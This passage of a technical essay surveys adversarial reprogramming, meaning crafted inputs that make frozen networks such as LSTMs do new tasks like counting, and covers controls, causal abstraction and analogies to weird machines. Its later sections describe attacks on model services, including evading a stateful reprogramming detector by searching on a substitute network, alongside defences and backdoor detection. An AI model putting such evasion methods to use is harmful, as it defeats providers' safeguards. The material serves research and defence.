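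Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy fell below 25% from 60 steps onwards. If accuracy here means the share of runs still correct, an average error rate of about 2.3% per step would explain the drop. For comparison, the adding program takes 62 steps when counter A starts at 20. Newer models may well stay accurate for longer. But in this setup the tape can be any length and the conversation grows with every step, so no finite list of checks can guarantee that a model will be right for runs of every length.

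## Checking that the trained network did the work

Even if a frozen LSTM meets all the conditions for a fair test of counting, its training may have contributed nothing, or the input program might be large enough to do the task with almost any network behind it. Four controls help to separate these possibilities:

- **Random weights.** The experimenter repeats the whole search on networks of the same design with random weights. If these count equally well, the design and the chosen inputs were enough.
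- **A small model.** The experimenter trains a simple model directly on the new task, with about as many adjustable numbers as the input program. If it does as well, the program could have done the task by itself.
- **A shuffled task.** Shuffling the answers, so that no rule connects them to the inputs, measures how much the program can memorise. Shuffling the data, as Elsayed and colleagues did with the pixels of digits, tests whether the network relies on a resemblance to its training data.
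- **Longer sequences.** A program that fails beyond the lengths used in the search has fitted those lengths without finding a general "add one".

Zhong and Andreas tested whether transformers 128 units wide could memorise a random answer from 1 to 512 for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. A fully trained transformer memorised 81% of the answers. One with random weights, in which only the token vectors and the output layer were trained, memorised 4.5%, or about 0.4 bits per trained number. At that rate, two instruction inputs of 87 numbers each could store about 71 bits. A list of 100 arbitrary answers between 1 and 100 takes about 660 bits, so the two inputs are unlikely to be a table of answers.

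### Untrained networks in the early experiments

Elsayed and colleagues repeated their search for a digit-reading program on the same six image networks with random weights. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Five of the networks reached between 10.3% and 45.4% accuracy, and the sixth, ResNet V2 50, reached 93.3%. The trained versions all reached about 95% or more.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming. They found the result surprising because other research had shown that random networks have rich structure. One explanation they offered was that the random weights were badly scaled.

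*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* reports the same control for LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs (which read a text in both directions) and convolutional networks (which look at short stretches of it). The paper also gives results for a small model consisting of a single convolutional layer with the same five-token window as the input program. The first column of this table gives the original task each untrained network was designed for.

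| Original task | New task | Untrained LSTM | Untrained bidirectional LSTM | Untrained convolutional network | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Surnames, 5 languages | 44.33% | 63.14% | 93.06% | 71.51% |
| Questions | Sentiment of Arabic tweets | 50.00% | 70.00% | 76.25% | 74.75% |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Questions | 28.23% | 80.01% | 33.45% | 83.77% |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Sentiment of Arabic tweets | 51.50% | 69.25% | 60.00% | 74.75% |
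| Film reviews | Sentiment of Arabic tweets | 50.50% | 84.00% | 84.25% | 74.75% |

The trained networks beat both controls in all 15 cases. The gap was large for the LSTMs, whose accuracy on the questions was 95.23% with training and 28.23% without. On the tweets, which have two labels, the untrained LSTMs did no better than guessing.

In other cases the gap was small. An untrained bidirectional LSTM with the film-review vocabulary classified 84.00% of the tweets correctly, compared with 86.75% for the trained one. The test set had 400 tweets, so the difference is 11 tweets, which could be due to chance.

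An untrained network also beat the small model in four of the 15 cases, so beating the small model does not show that training contributed.

The size of the input program may explain part of this pattern. On the tweets, the program's table holds about 430,000 scores for the surname network's 90 characters, 5.8 million for the question network's 1,205 words, and 48 million for the film-review network's 10,000 words. The untrained convolutional networks' accuracy rose in the same order, from 60.00% to 76.25% to 84.25%. A larger vocabulary gives the program more random vectors to choose from, so it may be able to solve more of the task itself. The small model in a counting experiment should therefore have at least as many adjustable numbers as the input program.

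### Bad scaling as an explanation

*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) tested whether untrained image networks had failed simply because their batch-normalisation layers had not been set up. These layers shift and rescale the signals that pass through them, using a mean and a variance recorded during training. In an untrained network these are 0 and 1 by default, so the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each network so that the layers could record realistic values, then froze the whole network and searched for a program that would make it classify MNIST digits.

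They also tried enlarging each digit to full size and blending it with the program, instead of placing a small digit inside a frame. The digit contributed about 4.6% of each pixel's value. The next table covers the four designs that both papers tested.

| Network with random weights | Elsayed and colleagues: default normalisation, frame | Englert and Lazić: recorded normalisation, blending |
|---|---|---|
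| Inception V3 | 45.39% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.25% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.56% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.32% | 72.0% |

Two other designs, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, reached 91.1% and 91.8%. The trained networks of 2018 still did better, but usually by less than ten percentage points. The normalisation may not explain the whole improvement, because Englert and Lazić tried many blending proportions, and blending generally gave better results than the frame. Still, the results undermine the early conclusion that reprogramming depends mainly on training.

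A random LSTM could fail for a similar reason. If its biases are zero and its weights are small, its forget gates start near 0.5, so the search gets almost no signal from the early inputs. The experimenter can make the control fairer by shuffling the trained network's weights within each matrix and leaving the biases alone. This preserves the sizes of the weights and, roughly, the typical gate values, but removes the arrangement of weights that training produced.

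### Why random weights can be enough

Englert and Lazić also proved that input programs exist for a simple kind of random network. It has two layers and computes

N(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x)

where x is a list of d numbers and all the weights are random. In the new task, each case is a noisy copy of either a pattern φ or its opposite, −φ. The attacker adds a fixed program p to every case and wants N(p + x) to be positive for copies of φ and negative for copies of −φ.

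Call a unit helpful if a_j(w_j·φ) is positive. If a_j is positive, a helpful unit responds to φ and raises the output. If a_j is negative, it responds to −φ and lowers the output. Both effects are correct, whereas the unhelpful units push the output the wrong way. The attacker therefore only has to switch the unhelpful units off. Since

w_j·(p + x) = w_j·p + w_j·x

the program adds a constant to the signal entering each unit. The attacker chooses p so that this constant is 0 for every helpful unit and a large negative number for every unhelpful one.

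This gives one linear equation per unit, and the equations almost certainly have a solution if the input has at least as many numbers as the network has units. The earlier calculation for an LSTM with 64 cells relied on the same comparison. Englert and Lazić proved that the expected accuracy of such a program approaches 100% as d grows, provided the noise and the pattern size stay within certain limits.

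The new task is easy, though, because a small model that knows φ can solve it by checking whether φ·x is positive. The theorem therefore shows that a random network can be steered, but not that it contains any complicated computation.

### When training makes reprogramming harder

Training can even remove the variety of units that an attacker needs. Englert and Lazić considered the same two-layer design after very long training on two classes of data, where examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of different classes do not. They proved that the weights of every unit either approach one of two directions or shrink to nothing relative to the others. The trained network therefore effectively has only two kinds of unit, whereas the units of a random network point in many directions.

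For a large set of new tasks, no input program can then do much better than guessing as the input size grows. If the attacker fixes in advance which output stands for which answer, about half of all directions for φ fall into this set. The theorem assumes idealised training that continues for ever. Englert and Lazić left the question of whether long training has this effect in practice to later experiments.

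Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) report similar evidence in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*. They tested reprogramming on 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs reached 90% to 98% accuracy on handwritten digits. But networks trained on handwritten Chinese digits reached only about 20% on MNIST digits, despite the similarity of the two tasks. That was roughly the same as AlexNet, an older image network, with random weights. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works best when the network is large, its original data are varied and the new task is simple. If so, an LSTM trained only on a narrow task may be hard to reprogram for anything else.

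They also looked for a quantity that would explain success. Let g_i be the gradient of the error for case i with respect to the program, and let g be the average over all cases. For small changes, the best program moves against g, so reprogramming is difficult if the individual gradients cancel out. Zheng and colleagues measured this with

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖g_i‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If two cases have gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), for example, the average is (2, 0) and r is 2/3. In a search for "add one", r would be low if changes that helped at a count of 3 did harm at a count of 30.

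The correlation between r and accuracy was 0.98 after the search, but there was no significant correlation before it. In one instance, r started at 92%, but the final accuracy was only 21.8%. Englert and Lazić object that it is unclear how a quantity measured after the search could predict success. r could still help an experimenter diagnose a failed search, since a low r means that the cases require conflicting changes to the input.

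Zheng and colleagues' results with untrained networks also illustrate the problem of scaling. On MNIST, an untrained EfficientNet had an accuracy of 11.8% with or without the program, so the search had not improved it. Englert and Lazić reached 91.8% with an untrained network of the same family.

### Random recurrent networks with chosen biases

In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) asked what a network can do if its weights are random and only its biases can be adjusted. In a simple recurrent network, this means choosing the bias vector b while the recurrent weights W, input weights U and readout weights stay fixed. A bias acts like a constant input, so b is a kind of input program.

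They proved a theorem about systems that follow a continuous rule, z_{t+1} = F(z_t, x_t), and stay within a bounded region. For any number of steps T and any permitted error, a wide enough random network almost certainly has biases that make it match the system's output for T steps to within that error. The theorem covers ReLU and similar functions that are exactly zero below some threshold, so it excludes tanh.

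A counter with a limited range is such a system. Let x be 1 for "add one" and −1 for "subtract one", and let the new count be the old count plus x, cut off at 0 and N. This rule is continuous and keeps the count between 0 and N, so a wide enough random ReLU network with the right biases can count within this range for T steps with an error of less than half a count.

The proof uses a small network that follows the rule. A sufficiently wide random network will contain a close copy of it by chance, and large negative biases then switch off all the other units. Suppose the small network has two units, with one input and one output, and so has eight weights. If the random weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each must be within 0.05 of its target, the chance that a particular pair of units matches is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. A network of 160,000 units contains about 25.6 billion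 ordered pairs, so it would have one match on average.

An error of 0.05 is far too large for a good counter, since a leak of 5% allows counting only to 3 and back. Longer runs need closer matches and therefore wider networks. This is why the theorem fixes T first and does not guarantee a single set of biases that works for sequences of every length. The theorem also lets the experimenter choose the network's starting state, which an attacker may not be able to do. Williams and colleagues say that the widths in their proof are orders of magnitude larger than their experiments needed.

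One experiment used a non-recurrent network with 32,000 random hidden units for seven image-classification tasks and changed only the biases between tasks. The network did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks.

In another experiment, Williams and colleagues tried to make recurrent networks generate the rhythm of a van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a self-sustaining oscillation, with no input except the biases. They drew the entries of the m × m matrix W of random weights with a standard deviation of g/√m, where g is called the gain. The eigenvalues of such a matrix spread over a disc of radius about g. Choosing biases worked when g was at least 1 and failed when it was smaller. At a gain of 0.9, the network produced the first peak and then went flat. Fully trained networks with the same number of adjustable parameters worked whatever gain they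 started from.

Biases can change the slope of the activation function at each unit, and hence the matrix J of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, but they cannot change W. An ideal counter needs a J with an eigenvalue of 1, so a random network with a low gain may fail to count however well the experimenter chooses the inputs. Experimenters should therefore test random networks with several gains before concluding that training was necessary.

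Williams and colleagues also trained biases to predict one coordinate of the Lorenz system, which is chaotic, 27 time steps ahead. With 1,024 units, the predictions for unseen data had an R² above 0.99. But when the researchers fed the network its own predictions in place of the true values, its output drifted away from the correct path. Fully trained networks drifted too, so the problem was not specific to random weights.

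Good predictions of this kind are weak evidence that a network could count. In the prediction task, the network receives the true value at every step, which can correct errors in its state. A counter gets no such corrections, so its errors accumulate, as they did when the network received its own predictions.

An untrained control may also need a longer search. In a task of moving a simulated arm to targets, adjusting only the biases took about 10,000 passes through the targets, compared with about 1,000 for a fully trained network with as many adjustable parameters.

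### Why a real input is weaker than a bias

Williams and colleagues could set the bias of each unit separately. An attacker usually cannot, because a constant input θ changes the biases only by Uθ, and θ may contain far fewer numbers than the network has units.

The Lorenz networks, for example, received one number at each step. Adding a constant to that number would change all 1,024 biases together in fixed proportions, so an attacker would control one number instead of 1,024. An LSTM with 64 cells has 256 biases, four per cell. If it reads vectors of 87 numbers, a constant input can change those biases in at most 87 independent directions. Englert and Lazić's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the input has at least as many numbers as the network has units.

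The theorem by Williams and colleagues therefore shows that training is unnecessary given enough separate control over the units, not that an attacker can make a random network count. To make the comparison more informative, an experimenter can let the input program adjust fewer and fewer values until the random networks fail, then check whether the trained network still succeeds.

### Random transformers

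Zhong and Andreas found that random transformers also need to be wide. Their random transformer checked parentheses perfectly at a width of 1,024, but its median accuracy fell to 87.3% at a width of 16, where a fully trained transformer still reached 100%.

They also varied which parts they trained. When they trained only the vectors for tokens and positions, leaving the output layer random, accuracy on the parentheses was still 100%, so choosing the inputs was enough. Training only the output layer gave 92.3%, so a score of around 90% on this task is weak evidence that the chosen inputs had any effect.

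Zhong and Andreas attribute the successes to token vectors that confine the network's activity to a few directions in which the random weights already perform the required computation. To test this, they made random transformers up to 512 units wide imitate the outputs of smaller transformers. The error rose sharply as the smaller transformer's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. A wide random network might plausibly contain a single counter, since a counter needs only about one direction.

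*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, published in August 2026, proves a much broader result for a transformer with one attention layer and random weights. For almost any choice of weights, each function in a large class of continuous functions has a prompt that makes the transformer approximate it. The prompt is a list of freely chosen vectors that is the same for every query, and longer prompts give more accurate approximations.

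Each prompt vector stores a point x_i and the function's value there, y_i. The paper finds the vector by solving a small set of linear equations, two more than the number of coordinates in x_i. The equations make the attention layer return approximately

Σ_i K_i y_i / Σ_i K_i, with K_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/(2h²))

where x is the query and h controls how quickly a stored point loses influence with distance. Suppose the prompt stores the values of q² at 0, 0.5 and 1, h is 0.2, and the query is 0.6. The three stored values, 0, 0.25 and 1, get weights of about 1%, 86% and 13%. The answer is 0.346, while the correct value is 0.36.

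The random transformer averages the stored examples closest to the query. Like the lookup prompts of Petrov and colleagues, this prompt is a table and would fail a fair counting test. Random weights are enough to make a transformer a universal in-context approximator, so showing that a trained network is one does not show that training was responsible.

The paper's experiments give another reason to be cautious about failed searches. When the layers before and after the attention layer were also random, gradient descent found no useful prompts, but prompts calculated from the equations worked. The paper attributes the failure to the size of the random weights, which made the attention scores too large for gradient descent to work.

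### What each outcome would show

If a search fails on every network, the search method itself may be at fault. The experimenter should therefore also run the search on a network known to contain a counter, such as a hand-built LSTM. The table applies when the experimenter has done this and has given the untrained networks sensible scaling and enough search time.

| Outcome | What the experimenter can conclude |
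|---|---|
| The trained network counts, the untrained networks and the small model fail, and the program works on longer sequences | Training produced something that the program uses to count. This need not have been a counter during the original task. |
| Trained and untrained networks count equally well | The design of the network and the chosen inputs are enough. The result is no evidence about what training produced. |
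| The small model does as well as the trained network | The input program may be doing the task itself. |
| The program also fits shuffled answers | The program can memorise that many cases, so only cases outside the search are evidence of counting. |
| The program fails on sequences longer than those in the search | The network counts approximately over a limited range, and any claim should give that range. |
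| Untrained networks count but the trained network fails | Training may have removed the ability or made suitable inputs harder to find. |
| Trained and untrained networks fail, but the search succeeds on the hand-built counter | The search can find a counter that is easy to use. The other networks may have no suitable inputs, or inputs that are harder to find. |

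## What the results imply about hidden computation and security

If chosen inputs make a frozen LSTM add one, subtract one and test for zero, even on long sequences, they might be operating a counter that training left in the network. They might instead be exploiting a flexibility that any large nonlinear network has, or the inputs and the readout might be doing the counting together. Only a leftover counter would be evidence of computation hidden in the trained weights.

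### Three explanations of a working program

The network may already contain a counter left over from training, because counting helps with many ordinary tasks. A network that predicts text does better if it tracks how many brackets are open or how much of a line it has used, and LSTMs have developed counters when trained on tasks that required counting. If so, an attacker would only have to find inputs that operate the counter, which would explain why two short vectors were enough.

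The result may reflect the general flexibility of LSTMs. An untrained LSTM already has most of the parts of a counter, since its cell state adds and its gates open and close in response to the input. Wide random networks with well-chosen biases can also imitate a counter over a limited range. On this view, the search selects a suitable part of the network and switches off the rest, and the original training matters mainly because it gave the weights a reasonable scale.

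Apparent counting can also come from the inputs or the readout instead of the network. A readout that is a weighted sum of 64 numbers plus a constant has 65 adjustable numbers, so it can generally match 65 states to any 65 answers. If an experimenter records one state for each count from 0 to 64 and fits the readout to all of them, it will give every count exactly, even if the states have nothing to do with counting. The fit is evidence of counting only if it also holds for states left out of the fitting.

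| Test | Leftover counter | General flexibility | Counting in the inputs or readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the stored count directly | Later answers change by the same amount | Later answers change by the same amount | Answers change irregularly or not at all |
| Make the same change during the original task | The network behaves as if the count were different | No such effect | No such effect |
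| Repeat the search with random weights | Usually fails | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds |

### Changing the count directly

If every "add one" moves the state by the same vector d, the experimenter can add d to the state without giving the network any input. After five additions, adding 2d should raise the count to 7, so the zero test should respond after exactly seven subtractions. Adding random vectors of the same length should not have this effect.

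The network that stores its string as a binary number fails this test. The readout converts its states for abaa and aaba, 1.625 and 1.375, both to 3. Adding 0.25 to each state gives 1.875, which the readout converts to 4, and 1.625, which it still converts to 3.

To tell a leftover counter from general flexibility, the experimenter has to test the network on its original task. For example, after an LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ has read five a's, the experimenter can set the supposed counter cell to the value it has after three. If the network counts with this cell, it should now predict that the string ends after three b's. If it still predicts five, the input program is using a part of the state that the original task does not use for counting.

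In an intermediate case, training produces a cell with very little leak for some other purpose, such as remembering whether a quotation is open, and the input program uses that cell as a counter. Changing the cell would then alter the network's predictions about quotation marks in the original task, but not any count, because only the input program makes the cell a counter.

### Could a flexible mapping find a counter anywhere?

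These tests belong to a method called causal abstraction. By its definition, a network implements an algorithm if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that matching changes to both have matching effects. Researchers usually test this by running the network on two inputs. They take the part of the state that supposedly holds a variable in one run, copy it into the other run, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

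Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order.
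- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, a mapping exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. Roughly, the state still contains the whole input, so the mapping can decode the input, run the algorithm itself, and choose a state that leads to the right output.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time in models with random weights. Such a mapping could therefore appear to find a counter in a network that doesn't have one.

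Sutter and colleagues also found two signs that distinguish real structure from this kind of fitting. Linear mappings were almost perfectly accurate only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's improvement at the task. The nonlinear mapping did badly when the test sentences used names that were not in the data used to fit it.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Putnam and Searle that, if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived mapping gives somebody control over the network in principle, and are willing to call this implementation in a minimal sense. But people usually want an explanation that also predicts what a system will do with new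 inputs, and a mapping foreign to how the network works is unlikely to provide one.

This reply suggests that the mapping in a counting experiment should be simple and should work outside the range used to find it. For example, an experimenter who identifies the count's direction from counts of 0 to 20 should be able to predict what happens after setting the count to 50. A weighted sum with the same weights at every count is already simple enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also restricts its linear mappings so that they cannot make any vector longer, which prevents them from amplifying a tiny, irrelevant difference until it affects the output.

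However, even linear mappings can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra unit that is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if feminine. Nothing in the model uses this unit. A separate direction in the state makes the next verb singular if its value is negative and plural if positive. Suppose the two values are (−1, −0.5) for a sentence about a man and (1, −0.5) for one about a woman. If an experimenter treats the diagonal (1, 1) as a single feature and copies its value from the woman's sentence to the man's, the man's state changes to (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes plural, as if gender controlled it.

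A similar case appears in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. An almost purely rotational linear mapping picked out two dimensions of the state that seemed to hold the carried 1, and swapping values there changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting both dimensions only lowered the accuracy to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not rely on those dimensions.

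In both false features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. In a real feature for singular and plural subjects, the two could be aligned. An experimenter can run the same check on a counter by measuring the direction in which additions move the state and the direction in which a change affects the zero test. If a single LSTM cell holds the count, both directions should be that cell's axis. No fitted mapping is then needed, so the experimenter is much less likely to mistake a false feature for a real one.

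### Measuring how often the search misses a counter

A network may have suitable inputs even if a search fails to find them. To judge how strongly a failed search suggests that there are none, an experimenter can run the same search on many networks known to contain a counter.

The quickest way to get a test network with a counter is to build one. Petrov and colleagues suggest using their LSRL compiler to make test networks for interpretability research, and one of their example programs contains two counters. But a compiled counter has exact weights and few other parts around it, so a search may find it much more easily than a counter in a trained network.

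A more realistic test would plant the counter by training an LSTM on ordinary text mixed with counting exercises, in which three extra symbols mean "add one", "subtract one" and "is the count zero?". After confirming that the network counts, the experimenter would freeze it, remove the three symbols from the vocabulary, and search from random starting points for free input vectors that make it count. The vectors of the removed symbols are known solutions, so any failed search has missed a solution that exists. Starting some searches at increasing distances from these vectors would show how close a search must begin to succeed.

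The miss rate determines how much a failed search should change anybody's mind. Suppose a researcher initially gives a frozen network a 50% chance of having suitable inputs, and the search never reports a counter that isn't there. If the search found 45 out of 50 planted counters, a failure on the frozen network lowers the chance to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If the search found only 10 out of 50, a failure lowers the chance to just 44% or so. Even if it found all 50, its true miss rate could be almost 6%, since a search with that miss rate would still find all 50 5% of the time.

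The search also needs a test for false alarms. The experimenter can limit every forget gate to 0.9, so that no single cell can count past 2 and back, and check that the search does not report any single cell as counting further.

The measured miss rate is probably too low because it comes from tests on planted counters. The planted network was trained so that three particular inputs would operate it cleanly, whereas a counter that arose during ordinary training may respond only to a combination of inputs and states.

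### Weird machines and parasitic computing

In computer security, a weird machine is unintended computation driven by inputs. Elsayed and colleagues, citing a 2011 article by Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, describe weird machines as exploits in which crafted inputs run arbitrary code on a target computer. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term originally referred to finding and programming "an execution model" inside the target. For example, a program may reserve 16 bytes for a name but copy in all 20 that a user sends. The last four bytes overwrite whatever is stored next, which might be the address of the instruction to run afterwards. By choosing those bytes, an attacker can string together pieces of the program's own code.

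*Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016) distinguishes the states a programmer intended from the states of the processor, and calls processor states that don't correspond to anything the programmer intended "weird states". If an attacker can put the processor into a weird state, the program's ordinary code keeps running, and further input works like a series of instructions. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* develops a formal definition of an exploit.

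A frozen network that counts on command would resemble a weird machine, because in both the attacker changes only the input and the target's own mechanisms carry out the computation. Fixing individual mistakes would not help much in either case. An article in Communications of the ACM describes exploitability as "an endemic property of the target" rather than a programmer's error, and an LSTM's ability to add is likewise part of its design.

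But Dullien's distinction between intended and weird states is hard to apply to a network, because nobody specifies which hidden states a trained LSTM is supposed to have. A cell state of 50 with all the output gates closed may never occur on ordinary text, but the network's equations allow it. A network's instructions are also less reliable, because a processor adds exactly one every time, while a network's counter usually leaks. The consequences are smaller too, since, as Elsayed and colleagues note, reprogramming a network does not give the attacker access to the computer that runs it.

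They also compare reprogramming with parasitic computing, in which somebody exploits communication protocols to make other people's computers solve a problem. For example, a computer that receives a packet of data adds up its contents and discards the packet if the total does not match the checksum sent with it. A sender who writes candidate answers into packets can learn from the replies which candidate gives the right total. The receiver tests the candidates just by running its usual check, but the sender has to do more work to prepare each packet than the receiver does to check it.

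### The cost of stealing computation

A frozen counter has the same problem. An LSTM with 64 cells that reads vectors of 87 numbers performs 4 × 64 × (64 + 87) = 38,656 multiplications at every step. Using the adding program to move 100 from one counter to another takes about 300 steps, or nearly 12 million multiplications. An ordinary processor can do the same sum in one instruction.

The multiplications run on the network owner's hardware, but the attacker has to handle the communication. With an outside controller, the attacker has to wait for the result of each of 101 zero tests before sending the next instructions. If each exchange takes a twentieth of a second, the sum takes about 5 seconds, which is too slow to make stealing addition worthwhile. A program that used flags in the state would avoid the waiting, but the attacker would still have to send about 300 input vectors.

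Stealing computation is worthwhile when the network does a lot of useful work for each input. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a photo service reprogrammed to solve the image puzzles that websites use to keep out automated accounts. The attacker only has to add a stored program to each picture and look up the resulting label. The researchers see a greater danger in people using a service for tasks that violate its provider's ethical rules.

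Reprogramming also has legitimate uses. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) notes that researchers first regarded it as a misuse of cloud services, and uses the same procedure to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model.

### Defences

The usual defence against adversarial examples is to include them in training. Elsayed and colleagues tested an Inception V3 network trained this way, and their program still made it classify handwritten digits with 97.52% accuracy, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary network. They suggest the defence failed because an input program gives the network a new task instead of causing a particular mistake, because it can change the input by a large amount, and because a defence learned on the original data may not carry over to data from a different task.

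Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, proposed what they believed was the first defence that worked against reprogramming. They divide a network into blocks and train several versions of each block with different weights. Each time the network runs, it uses a randomly chosen version of each block. With two blocks and 30 versions of each, there are 900 possible networks, and an input program has to work on most of them. The defended network classified small photographs, its original task, with 78.69% accuracy, compared with 79.17% for the undefended network.

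Without the defence, Wang and colleagues could reprogram the photograph classifier to recognise digits with up to 95.07% accuracy. Random switching reduced this considerably and worked better than dropping units at random or adding noise. In a recurrent network, switching weights between steps could also corrupt a stored count, since a value written by one version might represent something different in the next. But it could equally damage the memory the network needs for its normal task, unless training had made the versions compatible.

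An attacker who cannot see the weights has to estimate gradients by sending many nearly identical inputs. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) built a detector for this pattern in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*. It stores each user's inputs in compressed form and measures the average distance from each new input to the 50 nearest stored inputs. If the distance is too small, the service blocks the account. They set the threshold to flag about 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

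They tested the detector on attackers who reprogrammed photograph classifiers to diagnose medical images:

| Attack | Inputs sent to the service | Detections | Share of possible detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search directly on the service | 43,680 to 134,400 | 779 to 2,266 | 83% to 97% |
| Search on another network first, then adjust | 4,680 to 26,400 | 73 to 461 | 68% to 89% |

The attacker would lose an account with each detection. On images of skin lesions, preparing the program on another network cut the number of detections from about 800 to about 75, with little loss of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it, and they assumed unlimited storage for old inputs. The defence also doesn't help if the attacker has a copy of the network, as anyone can with an open-weight model, because the attacker can then run the whole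 search on that copy.

Another option is input sanitisation, which disrupts reprogramming according to *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), though that paper is about a different attack. For a recurrent network that reads text, the simplest version is to accept only tokens from the vocabulary, as most services already do. The attacker then can't use free vectors, the input programs that give the most control over the gates. A service can also clear the hidden state after each request and limit the length of requests, so that no count lasts longer than one request. Nobody has published a test of these measures against a counter in a recurrent network, because nobody has published such a counter.

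### Does universal prompting make bad behaviour unpreventable?

Petrov and colleagues ask whether it is possible "to prompt your way into any behaviour", and they write that the answer matters for the safety, security and alignment of recurrent models. The worry is that if for every behaviour there is some prompt that produces it, no amount of training can rule out the bad ones.

Their theorem does not support such a strong conclusion, because it covers only networks with specially constructed weights, and the prompts it requires can be impractically long.

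More importantly, their prompts are lookup tables that already contain the answers. An attacker who used such a prompt to get dangerous instructions from a network would already have to know the instructions. The constructed transformers that run programs can calculate answers the attacker does not know, but the attacker could run the same program on an ordinary computer. Providers mainly need to prevent people from getting harmful knowledge out of a model's weights, or misusing the tools and permissions a model has been given. Universality proofs do not address either of these risks, and they also apply to some networks with random weights, which have no knowledge to extract.

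The argument is stronger for large language models trained to follow instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 applied about 2,000 arbitrary rules from a prompt without a mistake. A model that can follow unfamiliar rules for ordinary users can probably follow them for an attacker too, and training can remove that ability only by making the model less useful. But a provider may still be able to prevent bad behaviour by training the model to refuse some requests, checking its inputs and outputs, and restricting what its output can do.
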